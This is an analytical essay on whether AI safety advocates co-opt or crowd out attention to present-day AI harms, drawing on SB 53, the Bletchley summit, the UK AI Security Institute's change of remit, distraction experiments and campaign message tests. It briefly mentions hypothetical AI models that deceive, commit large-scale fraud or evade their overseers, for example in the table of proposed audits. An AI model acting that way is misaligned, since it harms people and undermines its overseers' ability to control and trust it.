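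| Case | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Hospital software passes over sick Black patients, and more than 50 die over several years | No. The deaths don't come from one incident of a listed kind, and the software is not a frontier model |
| A cloned voice tells thousands of voters to stay at home | No. Nobody dies, and nobody loses property |
| A developer's supplier pays labellers less than two dollars an hour | No. The model itself does nothing |
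| A frontier model, acting without supervision, cheats people out of more than $1 billion in one operation | Probably, as theft by false pretence |
| A frontier model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes |

The definition excludes bias and labour exploitation, and it covers deception only as fraud on an enormous scale. Other bills of this type were no broader. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, was narrower in one respect because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

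One part of SB 53 relates to the critics' concerns. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. Three of the consortium's 14 members represent labour organisations, and three more come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The work starts only if the legislature funds it.

Whether the law co-opts present-day harms depends on which document one reads. The legislature's findings, at the start of the law, warn of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and don't use bias or exploited workers to justify it. The committee's analysis, however, lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses as risks that have already had real-world effects. It also describes a secret experiment on Reddit in which a chatbot posed as a Black man to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement.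 The bill it recommends would have done nothing about that chatbot. This partly fits the charge, since the analysis cites present-day harms but recommends a bill aimed at catastrophe. However, the writers were legislative staff describing the background, and they state plainly that the bill is about catastrophic risk.

The same analysis quotes Hendrycks on persuasive AI. He fears that people who can't tell whom to trust will retreat into ideological enclaves, and that this would damage cooperation and civic life. He then adds that it would also make it harder for humanity to discuss how to reduce existential risk. The order of his argument suggests that he doesn't care about misinformation only for its effect on existential risk, since the damage to civic life comes first and would be bad enough on its own. A suspicious reader may still take his added point as proof that he sees misinformation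 only as an obstacle to his own cause.

The bill's author weakened it considerably to meet opponents' objections, dropping a requirement for outside audits, cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Losing the audits made little difference to victims of bias, because the auditors were to check developers against their own safety protocols. Many data labellers work for outside suppliers, but few would have qualified for the whistleblower protections even if contractors had stayed covered, because the law protects only people whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents. The final law was stricter in one respect, as it halved the threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries set in an earlier version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also analysed.

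Labour organisations backed a bill that did nothing for data labellers. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union among the supporters. The union may want safer AI for its own reasons, or it may have expected support for its own bills in return.

### Deepfakes, weapons and bail

Safety advocates have campaigned on more than SB 53. The Future of Life Institute has opposed autonomous weapons since 2015, when it published an open letter asking for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Armies can already build such weapons, and many critics of AI safety also worry about them. The campaign is evidence that safety advocates care about more than extinction, but not that they work on the harms they are accused of co-opting, such as bias, labour exploitation and misinformation.

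Some safety advocates have campaigned against deepfakes, which already harm people. In February 2024 Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley who works on extinction risk, organised an open letter asking governments to punish people who knowingly make or spread harmful deepfakes, and to hold software companies liable if their safeguards were too easy to get round. The Future of Life Institute ran a campaign against deepfakes in the same year. Such rules would help women whose faces appear in faked pornography, and voters who hear a faked president. They would also set a precedent for holding developers responsible for what their models do, which safety advocates want for other reasons. This mixture of motives doesn't matter much to the third part of the charge, because an advocate who campaigns for an effective remedy is doing more than a little about present-day harms.

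Encode Justice, a sponsor of SB 53, started out working on algorithmic bias. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant. Critics expected the scores to be biased against Black defendants. Encode turned to catastrophic risk later, so it probably didn't take up bias as cover for that work, but this history doesn't show how it divides its time now.

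No comparable campaign for data labellers stands out. The pause letter, the deepfake letter and SB 53 all leave out their pay and conditions.

### When specialising becomes neglect

Safety advocates have a good general reply, which is that specialising is not neglect. People don't usually blame a charity that hands out mosquito nets for ignoring cancer. A researcher who has spent ten years learning to detect deception in language models probably wouldn't be good at organising a union. If other people are working on bias, a safety group may be right to leave that work to them.

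Specialization fully answers the charge when a group keeps to its specialty in both its words and its work, as the Center for AI Safety did in the extinction statement, but only partly when a group uses someone else's issue to ask for money or votes. For example, a fundraising letter might open with a man whom police arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him, while every dollar it raises pays for alignment research. The charity may be spending the money well, but donors who gave because of the arrest have funded work on a different problem.

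Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish a division of labour from co-option. One is whether the group points its audience to the people who do the other work, by naming them, inviting them to speak or sharing a grant. This is easy to do, so a group that never does it should be able to explain why. Another is what the group gives up when a bill is in trouble. If its lobbyists always drop the clause on discrimination first, the clause was probably included for appearance. A third is whether the group supports other people's bills. In the session that produced SB 53, California's legislature also passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline workers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Whether SB 53's sponsors lobbied for SB 7 would be evidence of how they regard their union allies.

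A division of labour also requires other people to be working on the harms that safety advocates leave aside. Hundreds of researchers, along with lawyers and auditors, work on bias, and the field has two established conferences, so a safety advocate can reasonably leave the subject to specialists. Only a handful of papers and a few organisers address harms to data labellers, so the case for leaving that subject to others is much weaker.

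Some harms concern both safety and fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against having one group handle fairness and another handle alignment when neither asks how the two interact. They cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. A safety team that causes such a problem can't leave it to the ethics team.

AI safety researchers often rely on data labellers to rate what a model produces. The field is therefore one of the labellers' employers, so specialisation is also a poor excuse for ignoring how they are treated. Coefficient Giving could require its grantees to pay labellers properly and limit their exposure to the worst material, without any alignment researcher having to change subject.

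## Does talk of extinction take attention away from present-day harms?

A safety advocate who cites a present-day harm without working on it may still change how much attention other people give it. If an audience that came to hear about superintelligence leaves worried about biased software too, the people who work on bias have gained listeners without extra work. If the audience has forgotten the bias by the time she reaches extinction, those people have lost listeners to her, and she used their evidence to attract them. Distraction and co-option are separate charges, but co-opting a cause does more damage if it also takes attention away from that cause.

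### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence about individual readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, none of whom took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting any data. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

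Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about the harms AI causes now, a third read five about its benefits, and the last read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

The participants then rated several possible effects of AI. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the harm occurring within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

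| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
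| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are positive, although only the first, +0.18, is clearly more than chance. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

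The exception is the drop of 0.42 in how serious people in Study 2 thought the immediate harms would be. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values for the 69 hypotheses they had registered, which gives this result a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That cutoff is arbitrary, so a near miss is no reason to dismiss the result. Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt it. That study was larger, had each person rate every statement instead of one per category, and found a small rise. But it included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect confined to them. The drop also has a plausible explanation, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of the world.

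These experiments can't settle the distraction charge. A person can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but an editor with one front page or a minister with one free afternoon has to choose between them. The participants read five headlines, and nobody knows how years of such coverage would affect them. The co-option charge is about texts that mix the two subjects, like the card from the invented group Brake, but no group read one. A fifth group could have done so.

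Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised both the pause letter and the extinction statement, responded to the results by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction. He wrote that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for a different reason. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and he thought fears about the coalitions had not come true either. He said that since 2023 the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

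### Four ways it might happen

Critics seldom spell out how talk of extinction would harm work on bias. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms through four effects. The argument is that such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take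 attention away from present-day harms.

Those who reject this charge are most convincing when they dispute what talk of extinction has caused. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, where they usually play down the danger, as tobacco companies did. AI companies talk about present-day problems too. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable.

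Later events have weakened their evidence about politicians. They cite Governor Newsom's decision in 2024 to sign California bills against deepfakes and veto one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and vetoed SB 7, on using software to fire workers. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Neither reversal shows that concern about extinction was the cause. To use the SB 7 veto as evidence, a critic would need some sign that Newsom would have signed the bill if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

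Under the reconstruction, critics also have to prove more than they need to, since one of the four effects would be enough to cause some distraction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already offered a simpler mechanism, in which people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding where to direct it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers, and the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 fits their reply. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a budget on removing prejudiced text from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

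Another reply is that extinction risk deserves the attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the 2023 *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. As a crude standard, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. Many AI scientists' estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. On this view, a government that spends a day on extinction has not been distracted.

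Price's argument shows that calling a subject a "distraction" assumes it matters less, so people who disagree about the size of the extinction risk will also disagree about whether discussing it is a distraction. But even someone who puts the risk at 10% can't dismiss the complaint entirely, because a data labeller whose case drops off a committee's agenda has lost her chance to be heard, however good the reason. Price wants regulators to deal with both kinds of risk and regards the quarrel between the camps as the unnecessary distraction.

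### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a review of the evidence from late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The review is dated because it covers only the months after the pause letter, but it looked at the kinds of effect that a survey misses.

Fear of extinction had spread quickly that spring. Even so, Biden issued his order, and members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference between July and September, though introducing a bill takes little effort.

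The review also estimated how Google searches for various subjects moved with searches about extinction from AI, after allowing for general interest in AI. When extinction searches rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

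The method wrongly assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. A single event can also drive both. The pause letter led people to look up extinction, and it may have led them to look up Bender as well, because it cited her paper and she objected. If so, the Institute's misuse of "Stochastic Parrots" brought her some new readers.

Grants rose too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much a year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. These increases are good evidence against the fear that donors would quickly abandon the field, though a decline could take longer to appear because foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. They don't show whether the field would have received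 more without the extinction debate. Foundations had other reasons to spend more on AI after ChatGPT, and safety funders' budgets have since grown far larger than theirs.

### The Bletchley summit

The critics' best example from 2023 is the AI safety summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days earlier, more than 100 organisations had sent him an open letter of complaint. The signatories included human rights groups and trade union bodies, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data, a campaign group, had coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions.

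The letter called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, in a passage reproduced by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. It said that the companies building AI systems were trying to shape the rules, that organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that millions of people feel the harms "in the here and now".

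The complaint about the agenda was fair. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Some civil society leaders attended, but the signatories objected that the organisers had invited only a few. Survey respondents can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but the ministers had only two days, so three sessions on one subject left less time for another.

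The organisers had said in advance that they did not mean to belittle bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which they thought national governments and existing international talks could handle better. That was a reasonable way to plan a summit, just as a climate conference reasonably spends little time on litter, even if litter bothers the delegates more at home. Sunak is unlikely to have invited world leaders to discuss hiring software without the fear of runaway AI, so the summit may have taken little attention from work on bias.

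It even brought the subject some public money. On the second day, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a remit that runs from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control. The institute's planned work includes tools for checking training data for bias.

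### How bias lost its place at the institute

The arrangement lasted 15 months. On 14 February 2025 a new UK government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

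Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in a statement to Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (*AI Security Institute*, UK Parliament, 2025). That conflicts with the institute's 2023 remit. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, notes that the institute had examined whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects.

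Did talk of extinction push bias out? Meyer attributes the change to Britain falling into line with Donald Trump. Days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle (2025) gave other reasons in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, writing that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to make AI fairer and work on AI assurance.

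The critics didn't blame talk of extinction either. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts said the government was moving from safety to national security. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) objected to the use of advanced models in defence and warned that evaluators must be independent of industry. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that nobody would now deal with a range of harms.

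The timing also counts against concern about extinction as the cause. Bias entered the remit in November 2023, when fear of extinction was prominent in British politics, and left it in February 2025, when the US government, the most powerful in the field, was mocking the idea of AI safety. If concern about extinction had been crowding out bias, the order should have been the reverse.

Still, Kyle dropped bias and kept loss of control. In his letter to the committee, he warns that the models themselves may pose risks, and the AI Security Institute's 2026 research list includes alignment and control. The institute also kept work close to misinformation, under the heading of human influence. Kyle justified the narrower remit by referring to "the most serious risks", and the signatories of the extinction statement had spent two years arguing for a similar ranking. Their ranking may have made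 bias easier to cut, even if it wasn't the reason for the cut.

The episode looks more like co-option than distraction. A government listed bias among the concerns of an institute it had founded mainly out of fear of advanced AI, took credit for the institute's broad remit, and dropped bias when the politics changed. But ministers are not safety advocates, and the institute did some real work on bias first. The minister who dropped it also belonged to a different party from the minister who had added it.

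### The autumn of 2026

Extinction has since received far more publicity than it did in 2023. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with a similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

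Lichtenberg traces the post's reach partly to a present-day grievance. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices. There was no such anger when Hinton left Google in 2023 and gave his warning. If Lichtenberg is right, some people became willing to listen to a warning about extinction because they were already annoyed with AI companies over their power bills, which is the opposite of the effect critics describe.

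He also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Richards and colleagues had this copying in mind, and it could crowd out other subjects for a few weeks whether or not Coxon was right.

Critics restated the distraction charge within days. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who believed the advocates would miss the danger of economic and social upheaval. Ball (2026) made the charge in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin followed two days later. In October the Oxford scholars Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*,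 used the companies' warnings to argue that the public should demand more from them than promises of growth. Coxon's post had given all these writers a reason to raise other problems with AI and an audience for them, although they had to use some of that attention to discuss extinction.

That November, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a complaint that is harder to dismiss as partisan, because he thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. He told Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things, such as jobs and schools. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he fears that a public panicking about death won't discuss anything else. He didn't mention bias or data labellers, so an advocate who added a line about discrimination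 to her speech would not have addressed his complaint.

A fair test of his claim would compare how much newspapers and legislators said about jobs, bias and misinformation before and after September. Coxon's post provides a date for dividing the two periods. One early case is *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech Narayan (2026) gave as Britain's minister for AI on 12 October. He referred to the "extraordinary predictions" of recent weeks and then said that the government's responsibility began with new social harms. His first example was his ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

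The new measures listed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) include AI tools for cyber defence, plans for incidents involving autonomous agents, and possible rules for reporting serious incidents and near misses at essential services. None of them is aimed at bias. Hospitals are essential services, so a reporting rule could in principle cover software that passes over sick patients because of their race, but the government has so far described the rule in terms of cyber security and loss of control.

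## Is it honest to campaign on harms that are not one's main worry?

Budgets and bills show what safety advocates work on, but seldom why they talk about a particular harm. The best evidence of their purpose is a strategy that a few of them published. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe to stop opening with extinction and to campaign on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who turned to AI safety. The others come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

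In a footnote for readers from the AI safety community, they say they were among the people who were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger. They also say the purpose of changing the subject is to turn public anger about everyday harms into laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

This document is very strong evidence for the charge that safety advocates cite present-day harms for a further purpose. It doesn't fit the charge perfectly, since the four want public pressure on politicians more than they want credibility for themselves, and nothing suggests that they think the nearer harms are trivial. But they plainly recommend campaigning on these harms because the harms persuade people.

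### What the message test found

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor campaign subject because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect a machine takeover to their own lives. They admit that they borrowed this psychology from other fields and have no experiments showing that it applies to AI, and their own evidence is a message test.

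A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw 60 messages, including repeats, so each message came up about 3,500 times (1,063 × 60 ÷ 18). A message picked as most compelling 400 times and least compelling 150 times out of 1,000 appearances would score well, while one with equal counts would score around zero.

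Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children came next, and all three scored about the same, so their wording mattered little. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most age groups and other subgroups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

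A forced choice of this kind only ranks themes, so one has to come last even if it would move plenty of people. Picking a message in a survey also takes less effort than writing to a senator. The focus groups give another reason for caution about the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

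The score for inequality matters most to the charge of co-option, because that theme is closest to the concerns of AI ethics. It did poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more strongly than to any other theme. The test had no theme for bias, misinformation or the treatment of data labellers. Trippenbach and colleagues say that stories of AI bias, like stories of extinction, may seem abstract and remote from daily life. A campaigner who followed their advice would talk about teenagers and layoffs, and would have little reason to mention the Black patients whom hospital software passed over or the Kenyans who labelled violent text. So the paper does set out a plan to borrow other people's concerns, but most of them are the concerns of parents and workers rather than ethics scholars.

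*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports a British trial by the Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and the group then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a preference between slogans. Extinction again came last, but this time the top-scoring harm was one the critics care about. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had warned about the energy use of large models in the paper that the pause letter misused.

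The trial linked action to anger, to harm that is happening now, and to concern for other people. The essay suggests that software which filters women or people of colour out of job interviews fits this pattern. That is a guess, though a good one. If it is right, a strategist whose main worry is something else has more reason to campaign on bias than the American test implies.

The Social Change Lab has also proposed message testing of this kind. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it asked donors for $52,750 to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". The lab also planned to interview people in algorithmic justice and labour organising, and to offer them the results.

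### From a suicide to an audit

Trippenbach and colleagues' most developed example is suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, and in 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued over their son's death. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported the Raine case.

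Their plan for getting from there to catastrophic risk has several steps. A death that any parent can imagine makes AI a political issue. Legislators hear from bereaved families and from people worried about work or deepfakes, and begin to see these concerns as one issue, much as air pollution, wildlife and energy security came to be grouped as "the environment". They then pass laws that require developers to test systems before release, admit independent auditors, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators who have learned to apply these rules to chatbots can later apply them to systems that might escape control.

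The four don't claim that this will happen by itself. They warn that pressure could stall at "shallow" measures, such as symbolic bans and age restrictions on chatbots, which fail to build a broader capacity to govern AI. They also worry that parental controls and content warnings might "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity".

That phrase shows their priorities more clearly than the footnote does. A parent might judge an age limit by whether fewer teenagers die, but Trippenbach and colleagues judge it by what the government could do next, and on that measure a rule that satisfied the public could be a setback. Someone who cares only about suicide has good reasons to distrust age limits, since teenagers get round them and the limits do nothing for adults, such as the Belgian man whose suicide made news in 2023. The paper doesn't give these reasons. It also doesn't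 tell campaigners to oppose age limits, only to keep going once they have won them.

Their advice to tell vivid stories of present-day harm is harder to defend. They recommend such stories because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They say outright that the Raine case leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, and that stories like it are useful however common the harm is. A campaign that relies on this leaves the public with a false belief about how common these suicides are, whatever its true aim. Giving the number of known cases alongside the story would fix most of the problem.

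### Three ways to campaign on a second worry

An advocate who mainly fears extinction might campaign on the harm chatbots do to teenagers because she cares about that too. Campaigners don't have to tell an audience which of their worries is greatest, just as a doctor who speaks in favour of seat belts needn't add that cancer worries her more. The advocate's concern for teenagers is sincere, so their parents have no reason to complain.

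She might instead use chatbots as a strategic frame and say openly that she chose the issue because it persuades people. Her leaflet would describe the harm, then explain that her group mainly fears losing control of AI and thinks the same laws would help with both. Some parents would stop reading there, but those who joined would know the group's main concern.

A campaigner might also focus on chatbots because the topic tests well, and not tell readers that this is why. In an invented example, a memo tells staff at a group called Brake to lead with discrimination for that reason. Every sentence in such a campaign can be true, but it still misleads readers by giving the impression that the harm it features is the reason for the campaign.

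*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is open about its framing strategy, but mainly to other advocates. A mother in Ohio who sees a video about chatbots will not have read it. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs wider governance, so she would learn something about the campaign's broader aim. But they never discuss whether to tell her about extinction. Publishing a strategy is a good answer to anyone who suspects a conspiracy, but it doesn't inform the people the strategy is aimed at.

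Motives are often mixed, and an advocate may not know which description fits her. It helps to ask whether she would back the remedy if AI had no chance of causing extinction, and whether she would accept a remedy that fixed the present harm and did nothing else.

| Law proposed after a chatbot suicide | Worth passing if AI could never cause extinction? | Would it also reduce the risk of extinction? |
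|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | Yes, if they are hard to evade | No |
| Tests of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users | Yes | Barely |
| Liability for the developer | Yes | Somewhat |
| Audits for signs that a model evades its overseers | Hardly | Yes |

The first check is whether the story supports the request. If an advocate tells Setzer's story and asks for developers to be liable, it does, even if she also worries about superintelligence, and the parents who help her get what she promised them. If she asks only for audits of loss of control, the story supports her request very little. She could treat the death as a sign that the company is careless in general, but she would have to make that argument openly. Most of what Trippenbach and colleagues propose passes this check, provided that the tests and audits cover what chatbots say to teenagers. A law that covers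 only catastrophic abilities in the most powerful models, as California's SB 53 does, would not pass.

The second check is whether the advocate cares about the harm itself. An advocate who cares about suicide will be pleased with an effective age limit, even if she then goes back to worrying about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues do badly on this check, at least in what they wrote, because they use this kind of remedy as their example of falling short. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* does better. It concedes that the step from narrow harms to rules for the most advanced models is the least proven part of the case, and says that safer products for children would be worth having even if that step failed. But it also says "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", which is less reassuring for the allies.

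Failing the second check doesn't make a campaign dishonest. Bereaved parents may be happy to work with someone who wants their law for other reasons. But they need to know those reasons, because the difference will matter when it's time to negotiate. Suppose Congress offered to keep children off companion chatbots in exchange for a ban on state rules for the most powerful models. A parent might take the deal, and an advocate who fears extinction would fight it. Both would be sincere, but the parent would have reason to feel used if she learned of her ally's main worry only on the day of the vote.

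### The campaigns of 2026

The largest recent test of these distinctions is the Future of Life Institute's campaign Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that the group could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The announcement leads with jobs, families and children, and quotes Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, who brought the first American lawsuit against a chatbot company over a child's death. It never mentions extinction. The closest it comes is a reference to "extreme large-scale risks" in the standard description of the Institute at the foot of the page. The National (2026) reports that one of the adverts asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us".

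The choice of subjects almost exactly matches the message test of three months earlier, though the Institute may not have consulted it. The frame is hard to call hidden, because the Institute is well known for its views on superintelligence and has a public statement asking governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its worry about jobs also goes back at least to the pause letter. But a viewer in Iowa who watches one advert gets no hint of any of this without looking the Institute up, which most viewers don't do.

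On the second check, the Institute has some evidence in its favour. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to write a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work wouldn't help control a superintelligent machine. The partnership may also have won the Institute the governor's goodwill, but a group that cared about teenagers only as a way to reach legislators would have had little reason to write a course for counsellors.

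The Institute also had Garcia's consent. She chose to speak for the campaign, in her own words, about her son. "Stochastic Parrots", by contrast, was cited in the pause letter without the researchers' consent. Garcia's consent doesn't settle what the campaign owes its viewers, but it removes the complaint most likely to move a bystander, that a campaign has used someone's grief.

A month after the adverts began, the Institute and dozens of other organisations signed a common text. Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how about 90 people, among them church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and Trump supporters, met in a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing in advance who else would be there. The meeting was secret, but the resulting text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is public. Its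 signatories include the Seismic Foundation, ControlAI and PauseAI, which all campaign on catastrophic risk, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the parents' group Parents RISE!

Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* openly covers both kinds of harm. It demands that developers test chatbots for increased suicidal thinking before release, which mainly addresses a present harm. It also demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A union that signed could see exactly what the safety groups wanted. Some allies don't share those groups' worst fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). This is a good example of a campaign that discloses its aims, and people who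 disagree about extinction can still agree on its demands.

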